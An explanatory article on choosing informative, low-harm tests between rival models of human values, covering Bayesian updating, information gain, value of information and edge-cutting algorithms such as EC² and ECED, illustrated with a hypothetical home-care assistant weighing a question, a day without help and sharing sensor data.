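# Choosing Low-Cost Tests Between Rival Models of Human Values

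## What does it mean to test a model of human values?

A value model is a hypothesis about what a person or group values, precise enough to predict some of their choices or judgements. An agent that acts for people, such as a human carer, a robot or software, seldom knows which value model is true. It can assign probabilities to several models and look for a test, which is a question or action to which the models predict different responses. A question takes someone's time and patience, and an action performed to see how someone reacts may hurt them, sometimes badly. Research on choosing tests that separate the models and do little harm draws mostly on the statistics of experimental design and on reward learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they say and do.

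### The basic terms

A daughter believes that her father minds being late more than he minds discomfort. Her belief is a value model because it predicts that he will take the crowded early bus into town rather than the half-empty later one. A belief that her father "has his priorities straight" predicts nothing, so it can't be tested. If she writes her belief as a rule that gives each outcome a number, say 8 for the early bus and 5 for the later one, she has a reward function. Psychologists and economists more often call this a utility function. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) explains the term as an equation that takes in a person's situation, from the weather to a split of money with someone else, and returns a number for how much the person values it.

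The numbers alone do not settle what the father does on a given morning. He may misread the timetable or stop to talk to a neighbour. A choice model is the assumed link between values and behaviour, and it includes an estimate of how often the person errs. Psychologists have worked on such models since Thurstone's research of 1927, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts. The common idea is that every option has a hidden value, which the person perceives with some distortion. In the popular Boltzmann version, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply to many kinds of human behaviour, the formula is:

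probability of choosing an option = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β expresses how rational the person is. At zero the father boards either bus at random, and at a very high value he never takes the worse one. With rewards of 8 and 5 and a β of 0.5, he takes the early bus on about 82 mornings in 100. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula from a weaker assumption than near-perfect rationality, which is that the person on average gets within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Of all the models that fit this assumption, the formula adds the least further information about the person (in technical terms, it has maximum entropy).

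Suppose the daughter gives her own model a probability of 0.7 and a rival model 0.3. In the rival model, her father puts comfort first and the two rewards are swapped. These probabilities are her priors, the ones she holds before a test. She uses Bayes' rule to calculate her posteriors, the probabilities after the test. She multiplies each prior by the probability that the model had given to the response she saw, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. She then uses one morning's posteriors as the next morning's priors.

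She can test the models by asking a question (a query) or by acting in the world (a trial). For a query, she describes the two buses and asks her father which he would take. For a trial, she buys him a ticket for the later bus and watches whether he uses it or goes to change it. The query takes a minute, while the trial requires buying a ticket and spoils a morning if her first model is right.

### Why watching is often not enough

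Much evidence about people's values comes without any test. Jeon and colleagues list people's comparisons between two robot movements, a push that corrects a robot's arm, the use of an off switch, and a row of shoes by the front door, which someone must have made the effort to line up. They treat each as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody presented the options. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to do nothing rather than make its next move.

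This evidence is plentiful and nearly free. But everyday situations are often ones in which rival value models agree, and then no amount of watching will separate them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate the difficulty with the trolley problem, a case from moral philosophy in which a train will harm several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will harm one. They compare two reward functions. The consequentialist one ranks outcomes by how many people come to harm. The deontological one also counts what the agent does, and ranks it as wrong to steer the train into someone whom it would otherwise have missed. The two recommend the following:

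| On the current track | On the other track | Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | some people | stay | stay |
| some people | nobody | divert | divert |
| fewer people | more people | stay | stay |
| more people | fewer people, but some | divert | stay |

Reddy and colleagues imagine a training environment in which the situations in the first three rows are common and the one in the last row hardly ever occurs. Both reward functions would fit every label a user gave to the common situations, however many there were, and only the last row distinguishes them. Nobody would stage that situation, so their method, ReQueST, creates such cases as hypotheticals for the user to judge.

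A difference between two models that rarely shows up may hardly matter for an agent that only predicts, but it matters for an agent that acts, because its actions can make a rare situation common. Soares (2015) gives an example in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In nearly all of human experience, whatever looks and sounds like a happy person is a happy person. Examples drawn from that experience therefore fit two hypotheses equally well: that happy people are valuable, and that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A powerful system that settled on the second hypothesis could manufacture cheap animatronic figures in great numbers, and the two hypotheses would then differ on the value of almost everything in sight.

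The same confusion occurs in games for small stakes. In the standard dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum and the other takes what is left. If a player who is keeping the larger share gives away a little more, the other player gains and the gap between them narrows, so generosity and a dislike of inequality predict the same gift. Stanley and colleagues avoided this by having players choose between two allocations, with each of the four payoffs drawn at random from one to five, which makes 625 possible games. In some of these games, the two motives predict different choices. For example, a player might choose between three each and an allocation of three for themselves and five for the other player. A purely generous player takes the unequal allocation, and a player who only dislikes inequality takes three each. The player's own payoff is the same either way, so self-interest doesn't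 affect the choice.

Language models face confounded evidence too. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. From these choices, a health assistant could conclude that the patient wants a say in treatment, or that the patient likes family medicine. To test which kind of conclusion language models draw, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed each of nine models between five and forty choices by one user, in which they always paired a value such as avoiding harm with a surface feature such as formal wording. The model then had to predict the user's choice between one option with the value and another with the feature. On average, models predicted the option with the value in only 30% of cases. The number of examples made almost no difference. This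 is to be expected, because more examples don't help decide between two explanations that fit every example equally well.

The 30% is not quite an error rate, because the evidence left the question open. It shows only which way the models leaned. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect overlap is a worst case and that the value is not always the reasonable basis for a prediction. It is harder to excuse the follow-up result, in which the models went by the underlying value in just 33% of cases even when instructed to, although they could match options to values well once the values were named. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a better model cannot find a distinction that the patient's past choices do not contain. Making that distinction requires offering the patient a specialist who explains things well.

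### What it takes to refute a value model

One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a single answer rarely refutes a model of human values. People make mistakes, so an answer that is unlikely under the model may simply be an error. Such an answer lowers the model's probability without ruling it out.

Suppose, for example, that the daughter sees her father board the later bus one morning. With β at 0.5, her model had given that choice a probability of about 0.18, and the rival had given it 0.82. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of her model from 0.70 to 0.34. A second such sighting lowers it to 0.10 and a third to 0.03, but it never reaches zero. Jeon and colleagues show that as β grows without limit, each choice becomes a constraint that permanently rules out any reward function ranking the chosen option below an available alternative. This suits a chooser who makes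 practically no mistakes, but with an ordinary person, a single mistake could eliminate the true model.

In practice, an agent can treat a value model as refuted when its probability is so low that it no longer affects any decision the agent is considering. This threshold is lower when the stakes are higher. An agent choosing a bus ticket can ignore a model with a probability of 0.03, but that probability may be far too high to ignore if the agent's next action would be disastrous were the model true.

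The calculation also depends heavily on the choice model. If the daughter thinks her father careless and sets β at 0.1, the probability of her model falls only from 0.70 to 0.63 after the first sighting. If she thinks him careful and sets β at 1, it falls to 0.10. Two people with the same priors about his values can therefore see him board the same bus and favour different models. The calculation for three mornings also assumes that his mistakes are independent of one another. If his watch is slow, he will miss the early bus every day that week, and three sightings will provide hardly more information than one.

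Philosophers of science call this problem holist underdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, it arises because nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction leaves open which assumption to give up. When the daughter's prediction about her father fails, she may be wrong about what he values or about how reliably he acts on it. The same problem arises in experiments. Stanley and colleagues asked some participants to predict other people's choices. Their model used a single number for both how erratic a predictor believed the chooser to be and how erratic the predictor's own answers were, because the series of games were too short to estimate the two separately.

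### From value learning to the demand for cheap tests

The idea of an artificial agent that considers many value models at once goes back at least to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011). Dewey worried that highly capable agents built to maximise a reward signal would pursue goals that conflict with people's. He proposed value learners, agents that begin without knowing which utility function to maximise and learn it, provided that their designers can specify what counts as evidence about it. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what has happened so far, and it rates an action by its expected value across the pool. In principle, it can use the same calculation to decide when to look for more evidence, but finding a good test in practice is harder.

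Soares took up that practical side with a well-worn machine learning parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. The program did very well until it was given new pictures. All the training pictures with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on a sunny one, so it had learned to detect brightness. Soares argued that a value learner can make the same mistake, with consequences that are worse and harder to notice. To be safe, it must be able to find the features on which its examples give no guidance and ask its operators about them. Taylor et al. (2016) listed this problem first among eight research topics. They called it "inductive ambiguity identification" and described it as the problem of how to train systems to detect and report cases that their training data leave badly under-determined.

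Soares also saw that a system could do this and still be useless. He imagined one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether the human-shaped things need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. Any finite set of examples leaves countless features open, so the agent needs some way to tell which ones are worth asking about and how much effort each question justifies.

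Roger Dearnaley argued in 2023 that a system able to do scientific research must hold several conflicting hypotheses, revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, and devise experiments that distinguish them efficiently, with a risk and cost below the likely benefit of the knowledge. A value learner with these skills can apply them to the question of what people want. When it estimates the cost of an experiment, however, it does not yet know which hypothesis is right, or whether any hypothesis on its list is. Dearnaley therefore proposes that it estimate the cost under every plausible hypothesis it has thought of and weigh the results together, leaning towards pessimism because its priors are guesses.

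Some evidence for that caution about priors comes from people's guesses about one another. In experiments by Stanley and colleagues, the predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate. They also expected choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers minded being ahead more.

Dearnaley's analogy with science holds for the logic of the tests but is weaker on the harm they might do. A chemist who plans a risky experiment has a fair idea of what would count as a bad result. Someone who tests rival accounts of what a person values does not, because the accounts disagree about which results are bad. Dearnaley set out a requirement without claiming to know how to meet it, and he knew of no way to do all the necessary calculations with a deep neural network alone.

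### A home-care assistant and its client

In a small invented example, a robotic home-care assistant connected to sensors around the house looks after one client. It has three models of the client's values. Under Comfort, the client wants things done for them; under Independence, to do things alone; and under Privacy, to be unobserved. The assistant's priors are 0.5 for Comfort, 0.3 for Independence and 0.2 for Privacy, an informed guess based on earlier clients.

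Ordinary service will not help the assistant much in choosing between the models. If the client sends it out of the kitchen before starting to cook, the Independence and Privacy models both predicted that. If the client lets it make the bed while they are out in the garden, that fits the Comfort and Privacy models about equally well. The assistant has three tests in mind.

The assistant can pose a query by asking the client which of two described days they would prefer. In the first, the assistant cooks, cleans and lays out the clothes, and in the second, the client does all this while the assistant stands by. Comfort and Independence predict opposite answers. Privacy doesn't predict either answer with any confidence, because the descriptions leave out who is watching. Testing Privacy would require a different pair of days.

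The assistant can run a trial by withholding help for one day and observing what happens. The Comfort model predicts that the client will repeatedly ask for help and show some annoyance, whereas the Independence model predicts that the client will get on with the day. The Privacy model's prediction depends largely on whether the assistant also keeps out of sight.

Another way it can test the models is to send the home-sensor data to the client's family. The privacy model predicts a strong objection, and the other two predict a much weaker one. Nobody can undo this test, because once the family has read a month of records about when the client slept, ate and bathed, they will still know what they read even after an apology.

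Three problems make it hard for the assistant to design a test that would satisfy Dearnaley. First, how much harm a test does depends on the unknown values. A day without help is good for a client who fits Independence but miserable for one who fits Comfort, and sharing the sensor data with the family could cause little upset in one household and end all trust in another. Second, the client's answers may not reflect what they want. A client who longs for help may choose the independent day to avoid seeming needy, or may have misheard the description. Third, the list of models may be wrong. The client might want company above all, and pick the day full of help because the assistant will be in the room. The assistant would then raise the probability of Comfort, and become more confident with each similar answer.

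## Which test separates the rival models fastest?

So far the home-care assistant has only rough predictions of how its client will respond to each of its three tests. To compare the tests, it needs to know how probable each response is under each value model. Suppose that experience with earlier clients suggests these figures:

| Response | Comfort | Independence | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to the question | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
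| A complaint during the day without help | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| An objection to sharing the sensor data | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Here "yes" means the client prefers the day on which the assistant does everything. The last row counts any objection, even a mild one. A client who fits Independence nearly always objects, because relatives who have the records will start checking up on them, while a client who fits Comfort rarely does. The priors are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For now, the assistant assumes that one of the three models is true and ignores the cost of the tests.

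### Information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to compare experiments by how much a person can expect to learn from them, given what the person believed beforehand. He derived his measure from Claude Shannon's work on communication, in which the amount of uncertainty is called entropy:

entropy = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all the models, where p is a model's probability)

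Entropy is zero when one model is certain and one bit when two models are equally likely. The assistant's priors come to 1.49 bits. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the expected entropy after it. Some algebra turns this into a form that is easier to calculate:

information gain = entropy of the response − average entropy of the response once the model is known

For the day without help, the overall probability of a complaint is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.59, so the response has an entropy of 0.98 bits. If the assistant knew the true model, it could predict the response fairly well under Comfort or Independence (0.29 bits of entropy each) but not at all under Privacy (1 bit). The average of these entropies, weighted by the priors, is 0.43 bits, and the information gain is the difference, 0.55 bits. The same calculation gives 0.21 bits for the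 question and 0.83 bits for sharing the data. A yes-or-no response can give at most one bit, so sharing the data comes close to the maximum.

The subtraction in the formula is essential because the three tests have almost the same response entropy: 0.99 bits for the question, 0.98 for the day without help and 1.00 for sharing the data. Uncertainty sampling selects tests by this entropy alone, so it would give the highest score to a question so confusing that the client answered by tossing a coin.

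### Value of information

Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is knowledge rather than a decision. The assistant has to decide how to treat its client, and some of its uncertainty may make no difference to that. Value of information, a measure from Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), counts only what affects the decision:

value of information = expected value of the best action after seeing the response − expected value of the best action now

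Suppose that acting on the right model is worth 20 and acting on a wrong one is worth 0. Without a test, the assistant does best to act on Comfort, which is right half the time and so worth 10. If it first tries a day without help, it will act on Comfort after a complaint and on Independence otherwise. The client fits Comfort and complains with a probability of 0.475, and fits Independence and doesn't complain with a probability of 0.285. The assistant will therefore be right with a probability of 0.76, which is worth 15.2. The value of information is the difference, 5.2. For all three tests, the figures are:

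| Test | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| Day without help | 0.55 | 5.2 |
| Sharing the data | 0.83 | 5.5 |

Sharing the data yields 50% more information than the day without help, but it is hardly better for the decision. If the client doesn't object, the assistant can be 97% sure of Comfort. If the client objects, Comfort is almost ruled out, but Independence has a probability of 58% and Privacy 40%. The assistant will then act on Independence and be wrong about two times in five.

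A test can yield information that is worth nothing. Suppose the assistant words its question so vaguely that the probabilities of a "yes" are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The information gain is 0.02 bits, but Comfort remains the most probable model whatever the client says, so the assistant would act on it either way.

The stakes also affect the value of information, but not information gain. Suppose that acting on the wrong model with a client who fits Privacy does real damage, worth −40 instead of 0. The values of information become 2.0 for the question, 3.5 for the day without help and 9.7 for sharing the data. The most intrusive test therefore looks better as mistakes about privacy become more harmful, but the assistant has not yet subtracted the harm that the test itself would do.

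### Planning several tests

An agent that can run more than one test can't find their combined value by adding up their separate values. Assume the client's responses to different tests are independent once the value model is fixed. The question was worth 2.8 by itself, but it is worth nothing after a day without help, because neither answer could then change the assistant's decision. A better follow-up would be to ask the client to choose between two days that differ only in whether the sensors are on. Suppose the client picks the unobserved day with probability 0.1 under Comfort, 0.2 under Independence and 0.9 under Privacy. The day without help and this new question are together worth 6.7, compared with 5.5 for sharing the data, and they don't require showing the records to the family.

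Tests can also be worth more in combination than separately. The vague question was worth nothing on its own, but two such questions, answered independently, are worth 0.56 because two answers in favour of independence are enough to change the decision. An agent that looks only one test ahead would see no value in asking the first question, so it would never reach the second.

A complete plan is a decision tree that specifies the first test and, for each possible response, the next test or the decision to stop. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) explain in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that finding the tree with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. Fast methods probably can't even guarantee a cost much lower than the optimum multiplied by the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Agents therefore tend to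 use greedy rules. They score each available test, run the one with the best score per unit of cost, update their probabilities and repeat.

Generalized binary search, the greedy rule most people know from twenty questions, picks the test expected to rule out the most probability. It does nearly as well as the best plan if people answer without error and the agent needs to know exactly which hypothesis is true. But agents often need to know less than that, and then binary search can waste a lot of effort.

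Suppose a client has one favourite among 100 equally likely breakfasts, and an assistant can ask about one breakfast at a time. The assistant only needs to know whether the favourite is porridge, because it would have to soak the oats overnight. One question about porridge would settle this. But a question about any breakfast rules out the same amount of probability on average, so binary search may leave porridge until last, in which case it asks roughly 50 questions on average. Golovin and colleagues generalise this example to n hypotheses and show that binary search can ask n/2 times as many questions on average as the best strategy.

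### Cutting the edges between decisions

Golovin and colleagues proposed a rule called equivalence class edge cutting (EC²). The agent first groups the hypotheses by the decision they lead to. It then draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different groups, weighted by the product of their probabilities. A response cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. At each step, the agent runs the test with the highest expected weight of newly cut edges per unit of cost. It stops when no edges remain, because all the remaining hypotheses then lead to the same decision.

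The breakfast example has 99 edges, all of which end at porridge. A question about porridge cuts all of them whatever the answer, while a question about toast will most likely cut only the edge between toast and porridge. No edge connects toast and eggs, so the agent gets no credit for telling them apart.

Tests that take different amounts of time can be compared by the edge weight they cut per minute. Suppose that the home-care assistant only has to decide whether to do the housework or leave the client alone. Comfort leads to doing the housework, while Independence and Privacy both lead to leaving the client alone. One edge therefore connects Comfort to Independence, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and another connects Comfort to Privacy, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the client never answers wrongly, a three-minute conversation would show whether the client fits Comfort. Either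 result would cut both edges, for a total weight of 0.25, or about 0.083 per minute.

A one-minute question would show only whether the client fits Privacy. If the client does, which has a probability of 0.2, the answer removes both edges. Otherwise, it removes only the edge between Comfort and Privacy. The expected weight removed is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.13 in one minute, so an assistant using EC² asks the short question first. Four times in five, it then needs the conversation as well, so the expected total is 3.4 minutes, compared with three for going straight to the conversation. Greedy rules like EC² do make small mistakes of this kind, but EC² is useful because there is a limit on how large they can be.

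So far each hypothesis has predicted every response with certainty, but people make mistakes. Golovin and colleagues deal with errors by splitting the hypotheses. Suppose the agent has ten questions and knows the client will answer exactly one of them wrongly, but not which one. It replaces each value model with ten copies, one for each possible wrong answer, and divides the model's probability among them. Every copy now predicts a definite set of answers. All the copies of a model belong to the same group, so the agent doesn't need to find out which answer was wrong. If any two value models differ on at least three answers, the agent can work out which model is true.

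Often the agent can't separate the rival models even after running every test. It therefore lists all the possible sets of responses and groups them by the decision each would justify. It then runs tests to rule out sets until all those left are in the same group. This gives the decision it would have made with all the evidence, usually without collecting most of it.

### How far from the best plan?

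According to Golovin and colleagues, the expected cost of EC² is at most

(2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) × the lowest possible expected cost

where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. In the housework example, p_min is 0.2 and the bound is 4.2 times the optimum, compared with an actual ratio of 1.13. If the least likely hypothesis has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is 14.8. Splitting the hypotheses to allow for errors makes each of them less likely, so it raises the bound.

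The bound follows from diminishing returns. In EC², the expected weight that a test would cut never rises as responses come in. Suppose that at some point the best plan could cut all the remaining edges at an average cost of C. Its tests would then cut, on average, at least 1/C of the remaining weight per unit of cost. Since no test would cut more later in the plan than it would now, at least one of them must achieve that rate if run now, and the greedy choice is at least as good.

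The remaining weight thus shrinks by at least a fixed proportion for each unit of cost. Once it falls below the weight of the lightest edge, no edges can be left. This takes a cost of about C times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the total weight and the weight of the lightest edge. The total is at most 1 and the lightest edge weighs at least p_min squared, so the logarithm is at most 2 ln(1/p_min), where the 2 comes from the square.

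This sketch treats C as the same after every response, although the best plan may cost far more after some responses than after others. The full argument relied on a general theorem about greedy rules whose published proof contained an error. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) describe the error in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* and prove a weaker guarantee for the same kind of rule. They compare the probability that the greedy plan is unfinished after a given cost with the probability that the best plan is unfinished after a fixed fraction of that cost. For EC², their bound is four times the original, which is about 17 in the housework example, and 59 if the least likely hypothesis has a probability of one in a thousand.

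The original theorem is false in its general form. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) constructs a problem with four tests where the theorem implies that the greedy plan is optimal, but the plan can cost 1.15 times the optimum. Using a computer search, they also found a problem where the ratio is 1.3. These problems don't involve cutting edges between hypotheses, so the 2010 bound may still hold for EC², but relying on the weaker bound is safer. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) describes a different algorithm that also finds the right group of hypotheses. Its cost is at most the optimum multiplied by a constant times the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

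The ratio of expected costs can obscure a small risk of a very large cost. Al-Thani and colleagues compare two plans. The first costs M with probability 1/M and costs 1 otherwise, while the second always costs the cube root of M. If M is 1,000, the first plan costs about 2 on average and the second costs 10. But squaring the costs before averaging gives large ones more weight, and the first plan then scores about 1,001 and the second 100. The researchers proved that the greedy rule has a guarantee for squared costs too, though a much looser one. All of these results assume that the agent knows each test's cost in advance, which it seldom does when the tests concern people's values.

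### When information gain and value of information mislead

Golovin and colleagues show that greedily maximising information gain can fail badly, even when the agent counts only information about the decision. They show that greedily maximising the value of information fails in the same way.

In a concrete version of their abstract counterexample, a client has one of 1,024 profiles, each of which calls for a different decision. Ten yes-or-no questions would identify the profile, except that half of all clients answer this kind of question in reverse. One preliminary question reveals whether the client does this, so eleven questions are enough to identify the profile.

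A greedy agent never finds this plan. The preliminary question reveals nothing about the client's profile, so its information gain and value of information are both zero. The ten other questions also score zero, because a "yes" is equally likely under every profile until the agent knows how to read the answers. The agent's only other option is to ask of each profile in turn whether it is the right one. Each of these questions has a tiny positive score, so the agent keeps choosing them and needs over 500 on average. An agent using EC² does find the plan, because its hypotheses are combinations of a profile and a way of answering. The preliminary question or any of the ten others would cut three quarters of the edge weight, while asking about a single profile would cut well under 1%.

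Few clients answer in reverse, but similar problems are realistic. Asking how someone uses a rating scale, or whether they understood the instructions, reveals nothing about their values but may be necessary to interpret all their other answers. A greedy agent that counts only what it learns about values will undervalue such questions.

The failure depends on that structure. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) cites an earlier proof that greedy information gain comes close to the best plan, even with noisy responses, if the responses are independent once the target is fixed. The home-care example meets this condition as long as the client's responses depend only on which of the three models is true. It no longer does if some other trait of the client, such as a reluctance to say no, affects several responses at once.

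### Four theories of risky choice

To try their method on people, Golovin and colleagues chose a question that economists have argued over for decades, which is how people value a gamble. They compared four theories, each of which is a value model in the sense used here:

| Theory | What makes a gamble attractive |
|---|---|
| Expected value | a high average payoff |
| Prospect theory | a high payoff, with losses counting for more than equal gains and some distortion of the probabilities |
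| Mean-variance-skewness | a high average and little spread, with a bonus for the chance of an unusually large win |
| Constant relative risk aversion | a high payoff, but each further dollar counts for less |

Each test was a choice between two lotteries. Every lottery could pay −10, 0 or 10 dollars, and only the probabilities varied. Suppose one lottery has a 10% chance of losing 10 dollars, an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of winning 10 dollars. The other has a 40% chance of losing 10 dollars, a 10% chance of paying nothing and a 50% chance of winning 10 dollars. The first pays 0 dollars on average and the second pays 1 dollar. In the simulations, the probability of choosing a lottery rose with its advantage in utility, following the same kind of formula as in the example of the father and his buses. With the parameters that Golovin and colleagues used, someone who follows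 expected value picks the second lottery about 73% of the time. Someone who follows prospect theory, with losses counting 2.2 times as much as gains, picks the first about 87% of the time. A pair like this separates the two theories fairly well, but a single choice is not enough to decide between them.

With so many tests, the list of possible response sets is far too long for EC² to handle directly. Golovin and colleagues therefore devised an approximation called EffECXTIVE, which works with the probabilities of the theories themselves. It scores a test by how much it can be expected to reduce the quantity

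1 − (the sum of p² over all the models)

This is the probability that two models, drawn independently at random from the agent's current beliefs, will be different. For the home-care assistant, it begins at 0.62, and the expected reductions are 0.11 for the question, 0.24 for the day without help and 0.34 for sharing the data. Information gain gives the same ranking.

Golovin and colleagues first ran the method on 1,000 simulated subjects, each assigned a true theory at random. They measured how often each of six ways of choosing the next pair of lotteries identified the right theory after a given number of tests. EffECXTIVE did best, followed by information gain and then random choice. Value of information, binary search and uncertainty sampling all did significantly worse than random choice. This is surprising because an experimenter might expect any deliberate method to improve on random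 choice, which Stanley and colleagues used to set the payoffs in their dictator games.

The way these methods work may explain their poor results. Uncertainty sampling favours pairs of lotteries so evenly matched that the choice between them is almost random. Binary search counts the theories that a response rules out, and a noisy response rules out none. Value of information has the same weakness as the vague question to the home-care client, because one noisy choice often can't change which theory is in the lead. Golovin and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

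EffECXTIVE lost its advantage when the simulation became more realistic. In a second run with 500 simulated subjects, the parameters of each theory were also uncertain. For example, losses might count 2.1, 2.2 or 2.3 times as much as gains. EffECXTIVE and information gain both still beat random choice, but information gain was marginally ahead. Golovin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of parameters made the theories harder to tell apart and violated some of the assumptions behind their approximation. Together, the two simulations give an experimenter better reason to rule out the three losing methods than to favor either EffECXTIVE or information gain.

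The researchers then tested 11 people at the California Institute of Technology. Each made 30 choices, which EffECXTIVE selected in real time on the basis of that person's earlier responses. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers picked one of the 30 choices at random afterwards and paid according to the outcome of the chosen lottery. Expected value best described seven people, prospect theory two, mean-variance-skewness one and constant relative risk aversion one. (The text gives the first figure as "7 out of 10", but the counts add up to 11, the number of people tested.)

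Golovin and colleagues were not surprised that expected value did so well, because their subjects were unusually good with numbers. The two people whom prospect theory fitted were strongly averse to losses and to risk. The person who fitted mean-variance-skewness stood out in the last few choices by preferring lotteries that were worse by any ordinary standard (violating stochastic dominance). The researchers say they would need a larger sample to draw conclusions about the theories. The experiment does support the claims that an adaptive procedure can sort individuals into types within 30 choices and that people in the same room may need different value models. It provides weaker evidence that each person was sorted correctly. The researchers knew the true theory for simulated subjects, but for real people they had only the fit to their choices. One of the four theories was bound to fit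 best even if all of them were wrong.

### Noisier answers and more complicated models

Cavagnaro and colleagues developed adaptive design optimization for cognitive science in papers from 2010 and 2013. *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Clarte and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an influential approach. The experimenter scores each possible design by how informative it would be, averaged over the candidate models, their parameters and the responses they predict. After each response, the experimenter updates the probabilities and recalculates the scores. A common score is information gain, as in the home-care example. Psychologists have used the method successfully in experiments on memory and decision-making. The usual alternative is to fix a design by intuition, collect a lot of data from many people and only then compare the models, which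 the data may not be able to distinguish.

Chen and colleagues extended the edge-cutting approach to people whose errors are harder to model. People who misjudge a gamble will probably make the same mistake if asked again, a kind of error the researchers call persistent noise. Repeating a question therefore adds little, and the agent has to look for a different question that bears on the same distinction.

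A noisy response can't cut an edge cleanly, because it doesn't rule out any hypothesis completely. Chen and colleagues show with a small example that reducing the weight of each edge instead can make the agent prefer a test that reveals nothing. In this method, the probability at each end of an edge is multiplied by the probability of the response under that hypothesis. Three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the first two lead to the same decision, so the total edge weight is 0.24. One test is a pure coin toss, and the other reveals for certain whether the first hypothesis is true. The coin toss halves the probabilities at both ends of every edge, so it removes three quarters of the total weight, or 0.18. The useful test removes only 0.112 on average, so the agent would prefer the coin toss.

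Their own rule, ECED (equivalence class edge discounting), corrects for this. It leaves a hypothesis at full weight if the response was the most likely one under that hypothesis, and reduces the weight otherwise. It also subtracts an allowance so that a coin toss scores zero. Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for yes-or-no tests whose error rate is the same under every hypothesis. The number of tests in the guarantee is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate of the noisiest test. This factor is about 1.6 if people err 10% of the time and 25 if they err 40% of the time, and no choice of questions can make up for respondents who answer almost at random.

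Chen and colleagues ran simulations with about 16,000 pairs of lotteries and six theories of risky choice, including expected value, two versions of prospect theory and two theories based on the moments of a lottery. Over 1,000 random trials, ECED performed about as well as the naive method that their small example had shown to be flawed. A method that tried to reduce uncertainty about each theory's exact parameters, as well as about which theory was true, did much worse. The naive method failed in a second task, learning preferences from noisy comparisons between two items, where ECED beat every alternative. ECED needed about 12 comparisons to identify the right target out of 20 when the answers were nearly free of error, and many more when they were noisier.

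All of these methods need a formula for the probability of each response under each model. Many recent models of human thought have no such formula. They are programs that imitate a person step by step, and researchers can only run them and observe the output. Aushev and colleagues developed BOSMOS for such models. It runs the rival programs many times on each possible test and looks for one on which each program responds consistently across runs but different programs respond differently. This is the second form of the information gain formula, with the entropies estimated from simulated responses. After the person responds, BOSMOS runs more simulations to update the probabilities of the models and their parameters together.

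The method's main advantage is speed. Aushev and colleagues tried it on simulated subjects in tasks of memory, signal detection and risky choice. They report that it took less than a minute in most cases, whereas competing methods took an hour, and that it was about as accurate as methods that do have a formula to work with. An hour is too long when someone is waiting for the next question, so this speed makes adaptive tests of complicated models feasible for the first time. But these trials included no human subjects, and the true model was always among the candidates.

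Doing most of the computing in advance is faster still. Aushev and colleagues describe 2022 work by Blau and others, who trained a system on many simulated experiments so that it could then propose each new design almost immediately. As of 2023, nobody had applied this method to choosing between rival models. It also has a drawback for an agent that keeps learning about one person, because the experimenter must retrain the system whenever the priors change.

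## How can the cost of a test be limited when the values are unknown?

The home-care assistant has so far compared its three tests without counting the harm they could do, and sharing the sensor data looked best on both information gain and value of information. Subtracting the harm changes the ranking, but the assistant has to estimate that harm without knowing which value model is true.

### Two kinds of cost

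Spending time, money or attention is usually about equally bad whichever value model is true, and an agent can measure how much of each a test uses. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes software for online experiments that scores each possible question by its information gain plus a term for its practical consequences. When that term includes response times, the software gradually stops asking questions that take people too long.

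No clock or receipt shows what a day without help costs the client. The assistant has to estimate that separately for each value model. Suppose it puts these figures on its tests, in the same units as the 20 it expects from acting on the right model:

| Test | Cost under Comfort | Cost under Independence | Cost under Privacy | Expected cost | Value of information | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
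| Question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Day without help | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Sharing the data | 0 | 4 | 50 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −5.7 |

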